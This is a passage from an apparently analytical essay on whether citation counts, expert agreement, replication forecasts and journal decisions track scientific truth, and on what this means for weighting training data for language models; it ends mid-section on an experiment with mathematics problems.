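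Testing whether citations and expert agreement track truth requires a way to find out who was right without relying on reputation. The usual method is replication, in which other researchers study the same question with new data. A paper's fame has little influence on how the new data turn out, so replication is a reasonable test. However, a replication can also go wrong, and a failed one doesn't prove the original claim false.

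### Much-cited papers

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citation counts with the results of three large replication projects. Each project chose experiments from leading journals by a fixed rule, which made it hard to single out papers that looked weak. The analysis used the 80 studies whose replication results researchers had bet on in advance: 41 from the psychology project, 18 from the economics project, and 21 from the project on social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*.

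By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. This number has often been misreported. The paper says that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less", which means 153 fewer citations but sounds like a ratio. UC San Diego's press release *A New Replication Crisis* repeated the phrase, and the research magazine Horizons, in *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, changed it to "over 150 times more often". Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reported the number correctly. The gap was about 16 citations a year, or roughly 153 over nine or ten years. That is still large compared with the 6 to 10 citations a year that a typical recent paper received in the economics journals, or the 3 to 6 in the psychology journals.

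Among these 80 papers, those that the betting specialists privately expected to fail had more citations than those they expected to hold up. The specialists' expectations were fairly accurate.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They couldn't test this because they had no data on rejected papers, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose that half of all submissions are interesting and half are sound, with no relation between the two, and that a journal rejects only those that are neither. Half of the interesting papers it publishes are sound, and all of the dull ones are. If interesting papers attract more citations, the journal's highly cited papers are more likely to be wrong than its less cited ones, even though interest and soundness were unrelated among the submissions.

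A filter for training data also has to compare papers in *Science* with unreviewed manuscripts and ordinary web pages, and citations may well help with that. The 80 studies can't show whether they do, because all of them had already passed review at a leading journal.

Most other tests find no relation between citations and replicability, rather than a negative one. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap was small and not statistically significant in psychology alone. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) also found that citations in psychology do not predict replicability. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) used 190 replication attempts (80 successful) from eight sources, and 45,144 articles whose statistics a program could check for errors. Citation counts and impact factors (the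 average number of citations to a journal's recent papers) were weak and inconsistent predictors of research quality, and higher values sometimes went with lower quality. They did not register their analyses in advance and call them exploratory. None of these studies found the clear positive relation that would support citation weighting.

Evidence from medicine on journal rank is similar. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (2017) compared 156 studies that newspapers had covered with later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question. The meta-analyses confirmed 48.7 percent of them, and in the main groups it examined, the journal's impact factor made no difference. Meta-analyses confirmed only 34.0 percent of studies that were the first on their question, compared with 56.3 percent of later ones. This suggests that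 a new finding is less likely to be right than one that has already been tested. A filter that favours older, repeated claims would gain some accuracy for that reason alone.

A very high citation count also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the result. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 clinical studies with more than 2,000 citations each. Only 24 of them had a replication that met the review's criteria.

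Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read citations made to papers after they had failed to replicate and found that only 12 percent acknowledged the failure. The share was 15 percent for papers from *Nature* and *Science*, 12 percent in psychology and 9 percent in economics. They also found no significant change in the number of citations. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports that, across 228 psychology papers, a published failure was associated with an average citation decline of 14 percent. That decline grew over time, which may explain the difference, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had at most about four years of data after each replication project reported. But a 14 percent decline is small, and the earlier citations remain in the literature. Training data that includes the citing papers will therefore mostly present the original claim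 as fact.

### The SCORE programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), the largest recent study of whether anyone can judge published claims with little effort. It involved 865 researchers, and its main results came out in April 2026.

Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 well-known journals, in fields from economics to education. The new data gave a statistically significant result with the original pattern for 151 claims, or 55.1 percent. Some papers contributed several claims, and the success rate is 49.3 percent if each paper counts equally. On that basis, 40.4 percent of papers showed no significant effect, and 9.7 percent showed a significant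 effect with the opposite pattern.

The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one variable accounts for in another, so a typical effect fell from about 6 percent of the variation to 1 percent. Small samples in the replications don't explain the drop, since the median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But we should expect some decline, because Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results, and results that crossed the significance threshold partly by luck tend to look weaker the second time.

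The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Thirteen criteria gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, with a median of 49.3 percent. The most generous one pooled the original data with the new data, so the original result counted toward its own replication. Under any of these criteria, a filter that kept only papers from well-known social science journals would keep many findings that do not replicate.

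SCORE also checked papers without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), rerunning the original analysis on the original data gave at least approximately the published result for 74 percent of 143 papers, and exactly the same result for 54 percent. Independent analysts also reanalysed the data behind 100 papers in whatever way they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time, but only 34 percent of their estimates were close to the original.

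Papers that passed one of these checks were not consistently more likely to pass the others, which suggests that credibility is not a single quality. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations between the checks of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, although the way SCORE chose papers probably distorts one of the three. Other possible indicators of credibility typically had weaker correlations with the checks, ranging in size from 0.01 to 0.55 with a median of 0.08. If half of all papers replicate, and a curator splits them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half using an indicator that has a correlation of 0.08 with replication, about 54 percent of the higher-scoring half will replicate, against 46 percent of the lower-scoring half. The median covers a mixture of indicators, so it doesn't show how well citation counts perform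 on their own, but it gives little reason to expect that any readily available number will reliably identify credible papers.

### Forecasts by people and machines

People predicted replication better when asked directly. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, collected by two methods. In Replication Markets, participants filled in surveys and traded assets whose value depended on replication results. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates, which the researchers combined mathematically.

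The best-performing version of the markets was right about 76 percent of the claims, and the best-performing version of the group discussions about 78 percent. The medians across versions were 73 percent for the markets and 68 percent for the discussions. Mody and colleagues could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell which method is better. Both are probably better than guessing. When one claim had replicated and another hadn't, each method gave the replicated claim the higher score about 76 percent of the time.

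This skill may depend only partly on expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate and were right 59 percent of the time. Information about the strength of the original evidence raised that to 67 percent, not far below the experts. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) had experts and novices assess research on COVID-19, and likewise concluded that judging some findings may not require expertise.

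Forecasters may be relying largely on whether a claim sounds plausible and whether the numbers behind it look strong. That is sensible in social psychology, where many surprising results have turned out to be flukes. It would work badly for a correct heterodox claim, which specialists by definition find hard to believe. A forecaster who looked mainly at the numbers would treat such a claim more fairly than one who looked mainly at plausibility, but the overall accuracy figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of forecaster.

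Automated forecasts have a less consistent record. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on earlier replication projects and predicted 70 percent of outcomes correctly, about as well as markets of researchers. SCORE then commissioned three more ambitious systems, including a market whose traders were bots. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems reproduced the spread of human judgements to a modest degree but could not distinguish replicable claims from the rest.

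That result is already somewhat out of date. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition in which teams gave each claim a probability f of replicating. The competition measured error with the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
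|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | only 4 points more than the bottom fifth | |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* attributes much of the last round's setback to overconfidence. The claims came from a new source, research on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated than in earlier rounds. The models still ranked them fairly well. These figures look somewhat better than they should because they use each team's best model, but they show that a program can find information about replicability. A filter built on such scores would have a likelihood ratio above 1 for claims of this type, but it isn't ready to judge them. In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the Center wanted scores consistently below 0.20 before treating automated prediction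 as a practical solution.

### When agreement is evidence

Forecasting markets combine many opinions, and there is an old mathematical argument for why that should help. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785. Suppose that n judges, with n odd, vote on whether a claim is true. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

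P = Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

which simply adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right. With p = 0.6, a single judge is right 60 percent of the time. Among three judges, all are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 65 percent of the time. For 11 judges the figure is 75 percent, and for 101 judges about 98. Mediocre judges can thus make an excellent panel.

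The result depends heavily on independence. If 100 of the judges simply copy the other one, their majority is right exactly as often as that one judge. It doesn't take nearly that much copying to do the damage:

| 101 judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| 20 copy one judge, the rest independent | 71% |
| 40 copy one judge, the rest independent | 60% |
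| 100 copy one judge | 60% |
| All independent, each right 40% of the time | 2% |

When 40 of 101 judges copy a leader, the leader controls 41 votes. If the leader is wrong, at least 51 of the 60 independent judges must be right to outvote the bloc, which almost never happens.

Under the same assumptions, unanimity can be misleading. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before the vote, and that judges recognise true and false claims equally well. Each independent vote in favour then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each independent vote against divides them by 1.5. If 61 judges vote for the claim and 40 against, the odds are 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1. If all 101 vote for it but 100 of them copied the other judge, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A consensus signal that counted votes would still score the second claim higher.

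Judges can also share errors without copying anyone, for instance because they trained in the same departments or use the same faulty instrument. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 judges are equivalent in this sense to about nine independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that number above ten.

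The last row of the table matters most for heterodox claims. If a shared assumption makes each specialist more likely to be wrong than right about a question, a larger panel's majority vote is more likely to be wrong. Condorcet's theorem doesn't provide a way to identify such questions from the votes alone. A specialist may be right 90 percent of the time overall but only 40 percent of the time on the few questions where the field is mistaken.

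### Copied support in a real literature

The neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how this can happen in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce beta-amyloid, and that this protein, best known for building up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscle. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 relevant citations between them.

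Greenberg counted 220,553 distinct citation paths from one supportive statement to another, but much of the growth came from papers that had no data on the question and only cited others. The actual evidence was less one-sided than the citations suggested. Six early papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim, but they received only 6 percent of the citations to the early experiments, while the supportive papers received 94 percent. Later papers sometimes cited a hypothesis as established fact. Greenberg found the same habits in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, so the apparent consensus also helped determine what research got done.

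Greenberg's study covers only one claim, which he chose himself, and it doesn't establish whether that claim is false. But the incentive behind the pattern is general. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, and cite only a small fraction of the relevant sources. An author who needs a sentence of background has little reason to cite six papers that complicate it. This also helps explain how a finding can keep collecting uncritical citations after it fails to replicate.

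Copying is likely to be worse in a training corpus than among journal articles. A press release may become fifty news stories and several hundred blog posts, each worded differently, so a program that deletes duplicates will keep many of them. A consensus signal that compares documents would then count hundreds of agreeing sources, even though their information all came from one laboratory. Discounting copied support would require knowing where each document got its information, which most web pages don't include.

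Agreement deserves much more trust where people have had many separate chances to discover a mistake. Physicists and engineers have relied on the value of the electron's charge in many kinds of apparatus, and a substantial error would have caused trouble in most of them. The failure rate in SCORE's sample is no reason to doubt such results, because that sample consists of positive findings from the social and behavioural sciences. We can also learn little about heterodox claims from the replication projects, because they sampled only findings that reviewers had accepted. A forecaster could do well on all of these tests and still reject a correct claim that contradicts the textbooks.

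## How often is correct work ignored or rejected for years?

No database records which papers are correct, so researchers study citations to estimate how often good work goes unrecognised. They look for delayed recognition, where a paper gets few citations for years and then many. Extreme cases, called sleeping beauties, are very rare among all journal papers and somewhat less rare among those that eventually prove important. Milder delays of a few years are common for unusual work. These probably matter most to curators of training data, who would have to use citations to score new papers before the counts had recovered.

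### Counting late recognition

*Better late than never?* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003) tracked citations to about 450,000 papers from 1980 over 21 years. Sixty of them, or 1.3 in every 10,000, had at most one citation in their first three years but then collected at least 50, and at least ten times the average for their journal. Sixteen met a stricter test, which allowed at most two citations in the first five years.

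Few papers recovered even partly from a slow start. A quarter of all papers from 1980 had more than 15 citations by 2000, compared with only 0.3 percent of those uncited in their first five years. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, concluded that nearly all significant research attracts citations within three to five years. Garfield, who had founded the citation index behind the data, had also written an essay on delayed recognition in 1980. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other people had cited the essay only 10 times by 2004, and that it began to attract more citations in 2007.

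The name "sleeping beauty" is also from 2004, when van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, examined about a million papers from 1988. Forty-eight of them had at most 10 citations in their first ten years and more than 20 in the next four. Another 311 had between 11 and 20 citations in the first ten years before a similar rise. Across several publication years, the number of such papers, N, roughly followed

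N ∝ s^−2.7 × c_s^2.5 × c_w^−6.6

where s is the length of the quiet period, c_s the number of citations during it, and c_w the number in the four years afterwards. Doubling the quiet period makes a late rise about 6.5 times rarer. Doubling the size of the rise makes it nearly a hundred times rarer.

Later studies looked only at papers that had few citations at first, and counted how many were eventually cited often. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) covered physics, chemistry and engineering, and *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) covered medicine.

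| Count | Out of | Quiet period | Citations required afterwards | Late risers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues, looser test | all papers, 1980 | 3 years, at most 1 citation | 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 1.3 |
| Glänzel and colleagues, stricter test | all papers, 1980 | 5 years, at most 2 | 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 0.4 |
| van Raan, all fields | all papers, 1988 | 10 years, at most 10 | more than 20 in 4 years | 0.5 |
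| van Raan, physics | quiet papers, 1980–1994 | 10 years, at most 10 | 50 in 10 years | 3.8 |
| van Raan, chemistry | quiet papers, 1980–1994 | 10 years, at most 10 | 50 in 10 years | 2.3 |
| van Raan and Winnink, medicine | quiet papers, 1980–2007 | 5 years, at most 5 | 25 in 5 years | 12 |

These rates are low partly because most papers never become important. A more useful figure for a curator is the share of important papers that were rarely cited at first. Van Raan and Winnink's data allow a rough estimate for medicine. Of about 290,000 medical papers from 2000, 343 averaged at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. By 2018, 57 percent of those 343, or about 195, were in the most cited tenth of medical papers from 2000. That tenth contains about 29,000 papers, so the share is roughly one in 150. The true share must be somewhat higher,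 because a paper that recovered more slowly could also have reached the top tenth.

The share of medical papers with few citations for five years and a later rise doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, but by 2007 it had fallen back to about its level of twenty years earlier. Van Raan and Winnink attribute the fall to the spread of online access to journals, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

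### Measuring delay without a cutoff

Each of these counts depends on cutoffs that somebody had to choose. Ke and colleagues avoided them with a measure called the beauty coefficient, B, which they calculated for 22,379,244 papers in the natural and social sciences. It compares a paper's citation history with a straight line running from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year:

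B = Σ_{t=0}^{t_m} (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), with ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_{t_m} − c_0) × t/t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, t_m is the year with the most citations, and ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t. Each year in which the paper's citations fall below the line adds to B. The division gives a shortfall less weight if the paper had several citations that year.

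Take a paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10, its best year. The line rises by 2 each year, and the divisor is 1 throughout the quiet period, so

B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90

Year 10 adds nothing to the sum, because the paper is then on the line. For any paper with no citations before its peak year, the sum simplifies to c_{t_m}(t_m − 1)/2, or roughly half the citations in the peak year times the number of years taken to reach it. A few early citations reduce B a lot. If the same paper had received 2 citations in each of years 1 to 9, B would be 36. B is 0 for a paper whose citations grow steadily along the line or peak in the year it appears.

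The top 1 percent of papers starts at a B of about 33, which a paper can reach with few citations. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and eight in year 10 would have a B of 36 if it never received more than eight in a later year. The top thousand papers, about one in 22,000, all have a B of at least 318. The highest value, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 article on adsorption by the chemist Herbert Freundlich. Citations to it began rising sharply in 2002.

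Ke and colleagues found that the number of papers falls smoothly as B rises from slightly below zero to more than 10,000, with no separate cluster of sleeping beauties. Any cutoff between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers is therefore a convention, which helps explain why the rates in the table differ about thirtyfold.

Luck alone may explain why some papers become highly cited late. Burrell (2005) argued in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that if citations arrive at random, a few little-cited papers will later gain many by chance, even if nobody overlooked their importance. Ke and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea by shuffling the citations among physics papers while preserving their order in time. The highest B in the shuffled data was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 had a B of 1,722. Simple chance therefore can't explain the most extreme cases, though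 a more elaborate random model might.

Many of them gained attention only when they reached a new audience. For about 80 percent of the top thousand papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 paper on making graphite oxide began to gather many citations only in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene, a closely related material. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a karate club went almost unnoticed for some 30 years, until researchers developing methods to find groups in networks adopted it as a standard test. In both cases, the people who would need the work were in another field or in one that did not exist yet. The original field had not rejected a correct claim. Inventors sometimes notice such work before scientists do. Van Raan and Winnink found that a growing share of medical sleeping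 beauties had citations in patents before scientists began to cite them.

### Unusual papers start slowly

A delay of three or four years would not make a paper a sleeping beauty, but it could still lower its score in a training corpus. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked for such delays in research articles from 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list brought together two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common:

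novelty = Σ_{new pairs} (1 − cos(J_i, J_j))

J_i is a list of how often papers in the previous three years cited journal i alongside every other journal. The cosine is 1 if two journals were cited alongside the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. In one of the paper's examples, three other journals were cited 3, 0 and 5 times alongside the first journal of a pair, and 6, 2 and 3 times alongside the second. The cosine is 33/(√34 × √49), or about 0.81, so the new pair adds only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

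Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann's 2004 paper on brain imaging scored much higher. They had put a slicing device inside an electron microscope so that the microscope could photograph a block of tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, which makes 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, all linking a materials science journal to journals in neuroscience and biology, and together they scored 8.99 out of 9. The method has since become important for mapping the brain's wiring, but the paper did not enter the most cited 1 percent in biology until 2012.

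Wang and colleagues counted a paper once for each field it belonged to, so their full dataset had 1,056,936 entries from about 674,000 papers. Only 11 percent of the entries cited any new combination of journals. The most novel 1 percent in each field, which they called highly novel, had 40 percent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 percent after 14 years than comparable papers without new combinations. That is a chance of about 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. The highly novel papers also had 17 percent higher odds of being in the least cited tenth.

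Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1 percent by citations when only the first year or two were counted, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. A citation signal based on two years of data would therefore rank many highly novel papers too low, while one based on ten years would tend to favour them. Highly novel papers also had 62 percent higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage in their own.

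Wang and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for field, number of references and number of authors, highly novel papers appeared in journals with 18 percent lower impact factors than comparable papers. Without those adjustments, novel papers were in slightly better journals on average. The adjustments are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the 18 percent figure could easily overestimate how visible the pattern is.

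Citing an unusual combination of journals is also different from making a new claim, and even more different from contradicting a field. A geologist could have defended continental drift in 1930 while citing only the usual geology journals. The results therefore apply best to interdisciplinary work and less well to dissent.

### What journals accept and reject

The lower impact factors might mean that leading journals reject unusual papers. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had data only on published papers. For *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues obtained confidential records on 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They scored each manuscript's novelty by the rarest combinations of journals in its references and its conventionality by the typical combinations, so a manuscript could score high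 on both.

The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32 percent. Reviewers were roughly neutral about novelty, but editors preferred the more novel of two manuscripts even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about both. Conventionality helped more than novelty, giving the most conventional fifth a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional, although *Cell* itself tended to favor less conventional manuscripts. Manuscripts with mostly familiar reference lists and a few unexpected citations had the best chance of acceptance.

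These figures omit some rejected manuscripts. The team usually took the references from the final version of a paper, so a rejected manuscript had a score only if it had appeared elsewhere. About half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing. If unusual manuscripts were more likely to disappear after a rejection, the figures overstate how well journals received them. The team had the original files for some *Cell* submissions, and novelty predicted acceptance in those as well, which reduces this concern for that journal only.

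The two studies are compatible. Many authors avoid the best journals because they expect a rejection, so a paper that had a good chance at *Cell* might appear in a lesser journal. That would lower the impact factors in Wang and colleagues' data without affecting the acceptance rates in Teplitskiy and colleagues'. The measures also differ, since a rare pair of journals has some precedent and a new pair has none. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that editors and reviewers tended to mark down manuscripts that drew on many different journals, which have the most opportunities to make a new pair. Even when an unusual paper succeeds, it may come out late. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports a study of about 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to process the more novel ones.

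Journals may also be more receptive to new ideas than funders are. Several studies have found that grant competitions favor conservative proposals. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, cited by Teplitskiy and colleagues, point out that an idea can surprise reviewers only if they doubted it beforehand. A manuscript contains results that may change their minds, but a grant proposal does not. Scientists abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders reject, so some correct ideas are probably dropped before they are published.

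The best-known study of rejected manuscripts, by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*, three leading medical journals, in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the accepted papers had more citations on average, but the 14 most cited papers were all among the rejected ones. Editors had rejected 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers. *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014) notes that Siler and colleagues took this as a sign that journals have trouble with exceptional or unconventional work.

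The rejection of all 14 of the most cited papers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the journals rejected nearly everything. They turned down 757 of the 819 manuscripts that were eventually published. If they had chosen the other 62 by lottery, there would have been a one in three chance of missing all 14. Editors rejected about three-quarters of all submissions without review, so rejecting 12 of the 14 that way is not far from what one would expect. The journals seem to have been no better than a lottery at spotting the most cited papers, though they were good at judging the rest. The figures don't show that the 14 papers were unconventional. Bloom, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, adds that its editors choose papers for their effect on clinical practice and their breadth of interest, and do not try to predict citations.

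Rejection is still informative on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts had, on average, 40.3 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Journals can therefore sort most papers sensibly and favor modest novelty while still missing some of the most influential work.

### Ignored work and opposed work

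A correct paper may have few citations because nobody noticed it, or because the specialists who did thought it was wrong. Mir and Ausloos trace the distinction to two essays. In 1961 Bernard Barber described how scientists resist ideas that conflict with prevailing views. In 1972 Gunther Stent described premature discoveries, which scientists neglect because they can't yet connect them to what they know.

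Larry Romans's 1986 paper on supergravity, a theory in particle physics, was premature in Stent's sense. It had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four, the most extreme case that van Raan found. The paper described a phenomenon that string theorists had no use for until Joseph Polchinski rediscovered it in 1995. A colleague of Polchinski's then remembered the earlier paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Without that coincidence, Polchinski might have received all the citations. A citation filter would have excluded Romans's paper throughout its first decade.

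Continental drift is the standard example of a correct idea that met opposition. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. His 1915 book set out the evidence, including matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. An English translation followed in 1924, and in 1926 American petroleum geologists held a symposium in New York where many of the speakers attacked the idea. The critics had some good arguments. Wegener's proposed forces were much too weak to move continents, and he thought Greenland was drifting away from Europe at several metres a year, which is hundreds of times too fast. Most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, when studies of the ocean floor showed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

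Geologists didn't ignore continental drift; they argued about it for half a century. A citation filter in 1930 would have been much less damaging than a consensus signal. It would probably have kept Wegener's book, because his opponents had to cite it, and it would have kept their criticism too. A model trained on the result would have learned both what Wegener claimed and that most geologists thought he was wrong.

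A citation filter that drops a correct paper does limited harm when other people are close to the same result. In 1963, two journals rejected a paper by the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley, which explained that stripes of alternating magnetism on the ocean floor were a record of the seafloor spreading. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published the same explanation in *Nature* that year. Morley lost much of the credit, but the rejections did little harm to geology because others had made the discovery at almost the same time.

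Doctors took much less time to accept that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most stomach ulcers. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach biopsies in 1979. He and Barry Marshall described them in two letters to *The Lancet* in 1983 and a full article in 1984, which linked them to gastritis and ulcers. At the time, most doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Many doubted that bacteria could thrive in the stomach, or suspected that they only settled in tissue already damaged. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed gastritis.

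Other laboratories soon found the same bacteria, and the 1984 article attracted citations quickly, though popular accounts often describe the two as outcasts. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Clinical trials took up part of the decade in between, and doctors were right to want them before changing a treatment. A filter that scored medical papers by their journal would have kept the article immediately, and one that used citations would have kept it within a few years. A consensus signal that compared it with the textbooks would have scored it low for longer.

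John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in the late 1950s, before Warren and Marshall did their work, but he could not get his results into a medical journal, so a citation filter would have had no article to score. His case also suggests why Wegener, Warren and Marshall are poor guides to how often correct but unorthodox claims fail. We know their names because they eventually succeeded and because they published where opponents could find and attack their work.

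### Papers that leave no trace

A late rise in citations does not prove that a paper was right, or even that it had been overlooked. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics is among the 15 most extreme cases that Ke and colleagues found, with citations rising sharply from 1994. Yet Niels Bohr published a reply within months, so leading physicists knew about the paper from the start. Experiments have also gone against the assumptions behind its argument that quantum mechanics was incomplete, and it became important because it raised the right question. A count of "sleeping beauties", or papers whose citations rise late, includes papers like this one along with correct results that were neglected.

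The opposite error is probably larger, because correct work that never gains recognition looks the same as work that deserved none. Ke and colleagues left out uncited papers, which made up about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in their database. Many of those were recent and may have been cited since. But of the papers from 1980 that Glänzel and colleagues followed, 21.5 percent, or about 97,000, still had no citations after 21 years.

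Nobody has checked how many of those 97,000 papers contain a correct and important result. If the share is one in 100, the total is nearly a thousand, or 16 times the 60 papers that were recognized late. If it is one in 10,000, the total is about ten, and most correct and important papers are eventually recognized. The citation data fit both estimates equally well. To find out which is closer, specialists would have to read a random sample of the forgotten papers and test their claims. Even that would miss abandoned grant proposals and manuscripts that no journal published.

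## What does a model learn when the correct claim is rare in its data?

A correct claim that few people have noticed usually appears in few of a model's training documents. If the model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text, it would repeat the claim about as rarely as the documents do. Experiments suggest that this is roughly what happens when the competing documents all make the same mistake, but that a correct claim does better when their mistakes differ from one another. A document's effect also depends on whether the model sees it in pre-training, in later fine-tuning or in a prompt.

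### Matching frequencies

Suppose that all documents on a question have the same wording up to the answer, and that a fraction q of this text, after weighting, gives the new answer. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the new answer. The part of the training loss that concerns this question is then proportional to

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. A model that minimised the loss exactly would therefore give each answer a probability equal to its weighted share of the text.

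Suppose 5 documents support a correct new claim and 95 documents of the same length repeat the old one. The new claim has 5 percent of the text, so the model gives it a probability of 5 percent. If a curator makes each established document count four times, the new claim's share falls to 5/(5 + 4 × 95) = 5/385, or 1.3 percent. The credibility weight multiplies the odds against the new claim by four, from 19:1 to 76:1.

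What users see also depends on how a system turns probabilities into text. Without the extra weighting, a system that picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would give the new claim 5 times in 100. A system that always picks the most probable answer would never give it, with or without the weighting. Many systems fall in between. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two one-word answers, so odds of 19 to 1 against the new claim become 361 to 1.

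In this example, most of the damage comes from the original 5-to-95 split. Weighting can do more harm when the split is closer. With 60 documents for the new claim and 40 for the old one, the same fourfold weight would cut the new claim's share from 60 percent to 27 percent and make the old claim the most probable answer.

Real documents differ in wording, so a model's answer depends on a claim's share of the documents that fit the question. A model can still give a heavily down-weighted claim when asked for it directly. For example, a model trained on the geology of 1930 might describe Wegener's theory of continental drift if asked about it.

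### Errors that agree with one another

If a model only matched the frequencies in its data, whether a claim was correct would not affect what it learned. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether correctness does have an effect by training models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

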